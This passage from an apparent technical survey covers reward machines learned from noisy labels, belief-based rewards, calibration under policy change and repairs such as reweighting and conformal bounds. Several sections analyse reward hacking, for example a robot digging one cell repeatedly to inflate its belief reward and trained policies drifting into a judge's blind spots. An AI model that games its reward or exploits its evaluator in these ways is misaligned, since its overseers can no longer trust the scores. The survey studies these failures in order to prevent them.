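| Red before green, blue any time | succeeds at all noise levels | worse with noise | succeeds, but slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at all noise levels | fails even without noise | no progress |

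Prob-IRM's final performance was usually close to that of the handmade machine, but it took longer to learn in the office environment because it also had to learn the task's structure. The weaker result on the four-location task came from one particularly difficult set of maps. ISA failed on the last task because its learning program ran out of time, so that failure is not evidence about noise.

The comparison with ISA shows that ignoring noise hurts performance, but it does not measure how much the belief-based reward contributes, because ISA also learns its machine from the noisy labels.

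#### Thresholds

The thresholding test isolates the tracking better. Parac and colleagues ran Prob-IRM on the coffee task with all relevant sensors noisy at a confidence of 0.8, but replaced the posteriors with thresholded labels. A threshold of 0.7 worked, but one of 0.9 failed.

The sensors' design explains the result. They produce only two scores, about 0.8 when they fire and nearly 0 when they do not. Any threshold between those values reproduces the sensor's output, and any threshold above 0.8 rejects every event. The belief update has the practical advantage of needing no threshold, but the agent also learned well with a suitable one, so the test offers little evidence that grading the labels improves the final policy.

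#### Longer tasks

To test how the method scales, Parac and colleagues varied how many locations the agent had to visit in order, with sensors at 0.8. Performance was high for up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

They explain that successful episodes without a label error become exponentially rarer as the task grows, which leaves too few clean examples for learning the reward machine. If each required alarm is real with probability 0.8, all of them are real 51% of the time for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. The decline in the experiment is steeper, probably because false alarms elsewhere in the episode add to it. The belief-based reward for a correct run with one alarm per location would roughly equal these probabilities, so the signal for success weakens as well.

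Learning the machine also takes more computation when labels are noisy. For the four-location task, ILASP used 0.2% of the training time on average with perfect sensors and 27% at a confidence of 0.8. In the worst run it used 75%.

#### When the correct machine did worse

When all the relevant sensors were noisy on the coffee task, agents with the learned machine outperformed those with the correct handmade one. The handmade machine moves from "no coffee yet" straight to "delivered" if coffee and office are true at the same step. With both sensors noisy, this has a small probability at every step, so belief in "delivered" builds up over a long episode. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the combined belief in the accepting and rejecting states reaches 0.5, so the false belief could stop the agent before it finished. Belief moved towards acceptance more slowly in the learned machine.

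Two machines can therefore give nearly the same rewards under perfect labels but quite different ones under noisy labels. A designer writing a machine by hand might do better to leave out transitions that almost never happen in reality, because false alarms can trigger them and move the machine to success by a shorter route. But part of the damage here came from the stopping rule, which a designer could change without changing the machine.

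#### A trained classifier

In the test closest to a real perception system, Parac and colleagues replaced the coffee task's simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on observations and correct labels from 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers could miss events or report events that had not happened, including ones irrelevant to the task. The average F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of events detected, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the agent had to avoid.

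Agents with the learned machine did only slightly worse than those with the handmade one, but both fell short of the best possible performance. The belief update thus worked well with simulated sensors whose exact error rates it was given, but less well with classifiers trained from data. The classifiers may have made more errors, repeated them in the same places or output the wrong probabilities, but the test does not separate these reasons.

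The shaping reward made a smaller difference. At every noise level in the coffee task, agents learned faster with it and received slightly more reward in the end.

### Learning the classifier from the task's own reward

Prob-IRM can learn the reward machine but needs a labelling function. In *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), the agent is instead given the machine but not what its symbols look like. The machine might require it to visit a pickaxe, a door and some lava, for example, when it cannot recognise any of them.

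A neural network assigns a probability to each symbol at every step, on the assumption that exactly one symbol is true. The machine is a set of matrices, one per symbol, and the belief update becomes

new belief = Σ (probability of symbol i) × (old belief × matrix i)

Every operation in this formula is differentiable, so the program can adjust the network to reduce the difference between the rewards the machine predicts and the rewards the environment gave.

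Umili and colleagues tested this in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. Over five runs per task, its rewards fell between those of an agent using a recurrent network and one given perfect labels, and were usually closer to the latter. Rewarding only success provided too little information to learn the symbols, so the environment also rewarded partial progress.

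A network can predict every reward correctly while mislabelling the symbols, for example by mistaking the pickaxe for the door and the door for the pickaxe in a task where the agent may visit them in any order. For tasks made up of visits, an average of 27 of the 3,125 ways to rename five symbols, including the correct one, fitted the task perfectly. The average was six for tasks that also forbade certain symbols. A classifier that learned a wrong renaming of this kind would be safe to use for its original task but could give completely wrong rewards under a new formula, such as "visit the pickaxe before the door".

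The environment's true reward was available throughout, so these agents had nothing to gain from fooling the classifier. The experiments show that a belief over machine states can help train a classifier, but they don't show that the classifier could replace the true reward.

### Beliefs about a vision-language model's labels

Parac and Ardon use the belief-based reward with labels from a vision-language model, and they change the belief update so that later labels can correct earlier ones. In Prob-IRM, belief only moves along the machine's transitions, so a false alarm can still have a permanent effect. The newer update also accounts for how well each state explains the latest label.

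Suppose a door cannot be locked again once it is unlocked, and a doubtful label has left the belief split evenly between "still locked" and "unlocked". The classifier is right 90% of the time, and a locked door has a 1% chance of being unlocked at the next step. If the next label is "locked", the belief in "unlocked" falls from 0.50 to about 0.10, because that label is much more likely when the door is still locked. The belief falls even though the machine has no transition from "unlocked" to "still locked".

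The update can also use facts about how predicates relate. In one example from the paper, every object in a grid has both a colour and a shape, but the model reports "red" and no shape. A machine that treated the label as correct would register a visit to a red object. The belief-based version takes into account that the label must be at least partly wrong, and keeps 94% of its belief in the starting state. If the model reports both "red" and "circle", the belief that the agent has reached a red object is 84%.

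To measure the benefit, Parac and Ardon trained agents on four robot tasks, using different ways of tracking the machine's state. "Simple belief" is an update like Prob-IRM's, and "informed belief" adds knowledge of what is likely in each state. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

| Task | Labels taken as true | Simple belief | Informed belief | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
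| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The simple belief was no better than trusting the labels on any of the four tasks, and its average was lower on three. The informed belief did much better on those three, but its machines also had states for preconditions such as "drawer unlocked" that the other two versions lacked. The gains therefore come from task knowledge in general, not only from the new update.

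A simple grid world with artificial noise, where all three versions used the same machine, allows a cleaner comparison. The agent had to visit six objects in an order set by their colours, and the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 2%. Agents that trusted the labels succeeded 55% of the time, those with the informed belief succeeded 79% of the time, and those with the simple belief never succeeded. On a task that required visiting three colours while avoiding triangles, the success rates were 70% for trusting the labels, 75% for the simple belief and 85% for the informed belief.

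Parac and Ardon attribute the collapse to the simple version's flat prior, which spreads the belief over too many states. If the prior gives an event a 50% chance at each step, a classifier with a 2% error rate leaves a 2% chance that the event happened even when it reports nothing. Over 47 steps, the average episode length in their data, that adds up to a 61% chance of at least one event. A realistic prior for a rare event would make this chance far smaller. A graded reward can be worse than a hard one if the probabilities behind it ignore how rare events are.

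The method also outperformed rewards based on the same vision-language model's judgment of the whole task. In the cube-in-drawer task, agents succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 6% when the reward came from the model's estimate of overall progress and 2% when it came from the model's judgment of overall success. Querying the model about one predicate at a time and using the reward machine to track the task history helped.

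These robot agents learned from fixed recordings, so they could not look for the classifier's weaknesses during training. The grid-world agents did learn by trial and error, but the classifier there was almost perfectly accurate. Whether an agent would learn to exploit a belief-based reward from an unreliable classifier remains untested.

The informed update requires the classifier's error rates, which Parac and Ardon measured on trajectories with correct labels. They also tested the update with incorrect rates. On the six-object task with 5% of the labels flipped, agents succeeded 52% of the time when the update used the true rate and 54% when it used half that rate. When it used twice the true rate, the belief became too spread out to learn from, and success fell to zero.

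## Correlated errors and miscalibrated probabilities

The belief update in Prob-IRM treats the evidence at every step as new. If a classifier gives the same doubtful score each time the agent returns to the same object, the update counts one piece of evidence many times. In 2024, Li and colleagues studied the consequences in agents that had to follow a reward machine without seeing its true state.

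### Four tasks and three ways to track progress

| Task | What the agent must do | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | dig up gold and carry it to a depot | which cells hold gold and which hold iron pyrite |
| Traffic light | drive through a junction to fetch a package, then drive home | the colour of the light when it reverses through the junction |
| Kitchen | make sure three chores are done, then leave the house | which chores are already done, until it enters the kitchen |
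| Colour matching | touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names, then enter a portal | at first, which of 18 colour names goes with which colour |

The researchers compared three methods of estimating the machine's state. "Naive" runs the machine on thresholded labels, and "independent belief updating" is a belief update like Prob-IRM's. "Temporal dependency modelling" uses a network to predict the probability of each machine state directly from the whole history of observations. In the gold mine, they replaced this network with a simple rule that updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell.

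Here, a method is consistent if it recovers the correct probability of every machine state when given the best possible model of the kind it relies on. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes everything about the environment, because an ideal model then predicts every label correctly. When part of the environment is hidden, only temporal dependency modelling is consistent.

In their counterexample for independent belief updating, an environment starts in condition A or B with equal probability and stays there. In condition A, the machine moves permanently to state u₁. The agent's first observation reveals nothing, so the correct belief in u₁ is 0.5. The second reveals that the condition is B, so the correct belief falls to 0. But the machine has no transition out of u₁, so the computed belief stays at 0.5 or more, whatever label probabilities the model supplies. Naive fails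 at the first observation because it can only represent certainty.

### What the agents did

| Task | Naive | Independent belief updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs at a nearby pyrite cell and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
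| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders about outside | enters and does the chores |
| Colour matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start. Independent belief updating applies that chance again at every step, so after t steps outside the kitchen it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that a particular chore has been done. After ten steps, this is 98% for one chore and 95% for all three, while the true probabilities are still 33% and about 4%.

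A better classifier would not help here because, as *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* points out, one third is the best possible estimate at each step outside the kitchen. The error comes from combining the estimates as if they were independent. Naive does well in this task by luck. One third is below its threshold, so it treats every chore as not done, which gives the agent a reason to enter the kitchen.

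The colour-matching result shows that an agent can sometimes compensate for an inaccurate belief. On recorded episodes from a random policy, only temporal dependency modelling tracked the machine's state accurately, but agents using the other two methods still learned the task. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents moved closer to the pillars, where it was clearer whether they had touched one.

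All these agents learned from true rewards, so they gained no reward from a false belief. Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of label model does not change which policy is best, because an agent that remembers its history can ignore a misleading belief. The policies in the kitchen and traffic-light tasks had a memory but still behaved badly. The false belief made the right policy harder to learn, though that policy would still have earned the most reward.

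### When the belief is the reward

That protection disappears if the agent's reward is the rise in belief. Suppose the task is "eventually gold" and the robot keeps digging in a cell that its model gives a 0.3 probability of holding gold. The reward is 0.3 for the first dig, 0.21 for the second (0.3 times the remaining doubt of 0.7), and 0.147 for the third. After k digs the total is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

| Digs in the same cell | Reward for the latest dig | Total reward | True chance of gold |
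|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Suppose a robot digs once in four different cells that each have a 0.30 chance of holding gold. It earns a reward of 0.76, which is also its true chance of finding gold if the cells are independent. A robot that digs four times in one of these cells earns the same reward, but its true chance is 0.30. Li and colleagues penalized their robot 0.02 for every move, and under that penalty the robot that stays in one cell would earn more than the one that visits four.

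A better learning algorithm would make this worse, because repeated digging is the best policy under this reward. A small penalty per dig would not prevent it either. With a penalty of 0.02, the first eight digs are each still worth making, and they bring the belief to 0.94.

Product truth values grow exactly as the belief does, much as they grew for the robot that waited at a spot with a goal score of 0.10. Robustness and Gödel truth values would stay where they were after the first dig, and a threshold of one half would give no reward.

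In the kitchen example, an agent rewarded for its belief that each chore has been done at some point would receive 0.95 by waiting outside for ten steps. This figure is calculated rather than observed, because Li and colleagues did not train any agent on its own belief.

### Small errors over long episodes

Even when the evidence at each step is independent, small errors in the per-step probabilities compound over an episode. Suppose a robot has a 0.01 chance of entering a hazard at each step. Its chance of staying safe for T steps is 0.99ᵀ. The table compares this with the values computed from two slightly wrong estimates of the per-step chance.

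| Steps | Estimate 0.005 (too low) | True rate 0.01 | Estimate 0.02 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

With the low estimate, the reward is too high by a factor of about e^(0.005T), which is 1.6 after 100 steps and 12 after 500. The absolute error is greatest around 140 steps, where the reward is 0.50 and the true chance of safety is 0.25. After that, both the reward and the true chance approach zero.

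An error of half a percentage point is hard to detect. A designer needs about 1,500 independent labelled steps to measure a true rate of 0.01 to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so in practice the number would be higher.

### Calibration when the policy changes

Calibration is the usual standard for trusting a probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) defines a predictor as calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, the event happens in a fraction p. Someone making decisions with a calibrated predictor can act as though it were the best possible predictor.

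In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose a version of calibration that is easier to achieve when there are many classes. It requires only that the expected loss computed from the predictions match the true expected loss, for a given set of loss functions and decision rules. This guarantees that choosing the action with the lowest predicted loss does at least as well on average as any other rule in the set, and that the decision maker knows the average loss in advance.

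The guarantee depends on two conditions that a learning agent breaks. First, it concerns an average over cases drawn from a fixed population, but an agent's actions determine which cases the classifier sees. Second, it covers only decisions based on the predicted probability alone, but an agent can also see its position or the camera image.

Suppose a robot can take a corridor with a matt floor, where the hazard rate is 0, or one with a shiny floor, where it is 0.02 per step. The classifier outputs a hazard probability of 0.01 in both, so it is calibrated as long as the robot divides its time equally between them. If the shiny corridor is slightly shorter, suppose training leads the robot to use it every time. The classifier's output is unchanged, so the computed chance of staying safe over 100 steps is still 0.37, but the true chance is 0.13.

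#### Which errors training magnifies

Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In the ideal case, this reweights the initial policy's episodes, giving an episode with reward r a weight proportional to e^(r/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the difficulty this creates for the reward model, which learns from the initial policy's data but must be accurate on the episodes that the new policy emphasises.

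If the reward is a probability that is exactly calibrated at every value, this ideal reweighting does no harm. All episodes with a reward of 0.8, for example, get the same weight, so 80% of them are still successes. Harm comes from departures from that ideal, such as a second influence on behaviour, like the shorter corridor, or an overconfident score that is too rare to affect the average.

Suppose 1% of the initial policy's episodes consist of ten digs in one cell, with a belief of 0.97 and a true chance of 0.30. The other 99% have a belief of 0.30 that is correct. The average calibration error is 0.007, which would look excellent in a test. With β = 0.1, each repeated-digging episode gets about 800 times the weight of any other episode. Repeated-digging episodes then make up 89% of the total, and the average calibration error rises to 0.60.

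#### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent random error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

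The effect shrinks when one option is truly better, because a lucky error is then less likely to decide the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one unit apart, so the effect shrinks less than the original paper reported. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time in that case.

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, from about 2.0 with 30 equally good options to about 3.2 with 1,000. Reinforcement learning compares very many policies, so it faces this effect as well as any selection of lucky steps within an episode. Purely random noise matters less here than repeated errors, because a policy's reward averages over many episodes.

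Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, the corrected value is

prior mean + (prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)) × (estimate − prior mean)

If every option has the same prior and error variance, shrinking the estimates towards the prior mean removes the disappointment without changing the choice. It changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisier ones shrink more. To apply this to a reward, a designer would have to know in which scenes the classifier is least reliable.

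### Measurements during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a judge's calibration on the answers that a language model produced while training on that judge's scores, whereas most tests of calibration use a fixed set of examples. The judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then left it unchanged.

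Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. This is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, after grouping answers with similar probabilities. The usual method, which uses the same underlying model's next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. The trained model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached by training with an answer key.

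Calibration can therefore persist under some optimisation. The test was mild, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters had only 100 steps to find weaknesses in a much larger judge.

The result was worse on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed before training. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign that the model was exploiting the judge, since the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%. The model still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on the same problems with the answer key.

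A change in the base rate could explain much of the overconfidence. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were correct. Once only 17% are correct, a stated probability of 0.50 should fall to 0.27 by Bayes' rule, if the judge responds to right and wrong answers exactly as before. The same problem arises with a robot's classifier whenever a new policy makes an event rarer.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested their judge on individual steps of written solutions, which averaged about five steps each. After calibration on 100 labelled solutions, the error per step was only 0.011. If wrong steps are rare and every error is an overestimate, the value of "always correct" would be about 6% too high over five steps, but three times the true value over 100.

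#### Better policies can leave harder failures

A judge's error rates can change even if the agent never trains on the judge's verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm place a cube in a tray. They trained the arm's controller only on successes that the simulator confirmed. A vision-language model also judged each attempt, using a low camera in front of the tray.

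Success rose from 66.8% without training to 97.0% with it. In some failures, called "hovers", the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. Hovers that the judge accepted as successes fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, but the share of hovers it accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

The change occurred because the tray's rim blocks the camera's view of the gap under the cube when the cube is below the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training removed most of the high hovers, so low ones became a larger share of those that remained. Part of the shift came from how the researchers refitted the controller, since refitting it to all attempts, good and bad, also raised the acceptance rate to 41.4%.

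For a reward, the most important change is the fall in total mistakes, which is an improvement. The rise in the miss rate matters for methods that use known error rates, such as the informed belief of Parac and Ardon, because a rate measured before training would be out of date afterwards. Parac and Ardon's tests suggest that an estimate somewhat below the true rate may do little harm, but those tests used random errors.

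#### A good average can hide the failure that grows

The drawer experiments from Luo and colleagues show how high overall accuracy can hide the errors that training magnifies. Before training, their reward model ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was one in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, the model ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were of other, easier kinds.

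The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Wrong-drawer episodes made up about 17% of failures before training and 34% afterwards. That shift alone would lower the overall figure from 85% to about 78%, even if the model's ranking against each kind of failure stayed the same.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues limited the policy to choosing among 24 fixed noise inputs that each led to different movements. One training method concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs. Wrong-drawer failures then replaced successes, and the success rate fell in both runs.

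### Repairs and their costs

#### Counting each object once

Li and colleagues' rule for the gold mine removes the reward for digging repeatedly in the same cell. A second dig there does not raise the robot's belief, so the robot has to try a different cell.

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, apply a similar idea throughout a grid. They keep one belief for each predicate in each location and update it with new sensor readings. They prove that the agent eventually learns the reward machine and a policy that completes the task, provided that, after some finite time, the estimated labels are more likely right than wrong. Their agents also received the environment's true reward.

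Keeping one belief per location requires a finite list of locations, and predicates whose truth at each location does not change. The method is much harder to apply to camera images, because the program must first work out whether two images show the same object. It can also replace double counting of repeated digs with double counting of repeated looks. If one look at a pyrite cell raises the probability of gold from 0.5 to 0.6, an update that treats five identical looks as independent raises it to 0.88.

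#### Predicting the machine's state from the whole history

A network that models temporal dependency does not need a list of objects, because it can learn which observations repeat earlier evidence. If the network's output were exactly the probability of each machine state given the history, this belief would be a safe reward on average. Across all environments consistent with the agent's observations, a policy could raise its expected reward only by raising its true chance of success by the same amount.

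But an agent often trains in a single environment. A probability of 0.6 may be right on average for cells that look like the pyrite cell, even though that cell never contains gold. An agent whose reward equals its belief would receive 0.6 there in every episode.

Training the network also takes a lot of labelled data. Li and colleagues used 2,000 episodes per task, each labelled with the machine's true states, and a new task needs a new network. They warn that rare transitions may not appear in the data often enough for the network to learn them. The episodes came from a random policy, so the reported accuracy does not show how the network would perform if an agent were searching for histories that the network gets wrong.

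#### Retraining on the current policy's data

If the classifier is wrong about the states a new policy visits, a designer can retrain it on those states. More of the original data is not a substitute, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly fits best where its training data are concentrated. Even with unlimited data from the first policy, the best fit for that policy is generally not the best fit for a later one.

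Their method needs no new labels. It weights each old example by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it, retrains the reward model with those weights, and repeats this after a number of policy updates. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, it gave better final policies than standard training.

Reweighting adds no information about episodes that were rare in the old data. In the repeated-digging example, 1,000 labelled episodes would include about ten of the kind that training favours. After reweighting, those ten carry 89% of the weight, and the whole data set is only as informative as about 13 equally weighted episodes. If the first policy never produced the exploit, no weighting can reveal it. Language models avoid this problem in principle because they give every possible answer some probability, but a robot policy may give some actions zero probability.

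New labels avoid this limit but require human time in every round. Retraining also does not correct the independence error. Li and colleagues kept training the label models on the agent's own data in the kitchen and traffic-light tasks, but agents using independent belief updating still stayed outside the kitchen, and Naive agents still reversed through red lights.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one reduces the need for retraining but also limits improvement. Luo and colleagues found that this only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures, which still rose with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint.

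#### Pessimistic estimates

A designer can lower the reward wherever the classifier might be wrong. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label robot attempts as successes or failures. Asking the model for a yes or no produced too many false positives. The researchers reduced them substantially by counting an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8.

The cautious direction in which to adjust a predicate's probability depends on where the predicate appears in the formula. Caution means lowering the probability of the goal in F goal and raising the probability of the hazard in G ¬hazard. For G(red light → F stopped), the designer has to raise the probability of a red light and lower the probability of having stopped.

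The effect of a pessimistic estimate also grows with episode length. Using a hazard rate of 0.02 instead of the true 0.01 cuts the reward for 100 safe steps from 0.37 to 0.13, and over 500 steps the reward is too close to zero to learn much from. Pessimism doesn't prevent double counting either. If the designer lowers the gold cell's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, ten digs still earn a reward of 0.65.

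The reward model in *SOLE-R1* tends to give low progress scores when it is unsure. This reduces reward hacking, but the model may then give no credit for near misses that the agent has to pass through on the way to success. Many of the failed policies scored low on both predicted and true success, which suggests that they had too little reward to learn from.

#### Conformal bounds on robustness

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a bound on a new error that holds with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses it to predict whether an aircraft or a self-driving car will satisfy an STL formula. The errors in that paper come from predicting future positions, but the same calculation works for classifier errors if the true robustness of some episodes is known.

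For each of k calibration episodes, the designer computes

error = computed robustness − true robustness

and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To allow a failure probability of δ, the bound C is the error in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 episodes and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. For a new episode from the same source, the true robustness is then at least the computed robustness minus C, with probability at least 95%. Unlike the worst-case bound on min and max, this does not require a known largest error.

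Using this lower bound as the reward would achieve little, because C is the same for every episode and subtracting a constant from every episode's reward does not change which policy is best. The bound is more useful as a cut-off, with a reward of 1 only if the computed robustness exceeds C. False successes then make up at most 5% of all episodes, but if the initial policy passes the cut-off in only 5% of episodes, all of those passes could be false.

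The guarantee also assumes that calibration episodes and new episodes come from the same distribution, but training changes that distribution. If training makes no episode more than W times as likely as before, the probability of a false success is at most Wδ. In the repeated-digging example, W is about 89, so keeping false successes below 5% would require a δ of about 0.0006 and roughly 1,800 labelled episodes. If the new policy produces an episode that the old one would never produce, no finite W exists.

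*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) increases C to allow for a shift between the calibration and test distributions. In a test where the bound was meant to hold 80% of the time, only this version reached that rate. Using it for training would mean choosing how large a shift to allow before knowing which states the policy will visit.

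The method is better suited to a fixed policy after training. A designer can then label new episodes from that policy and recompute C, and the bound holds for the policy as long as the environment stays the same.
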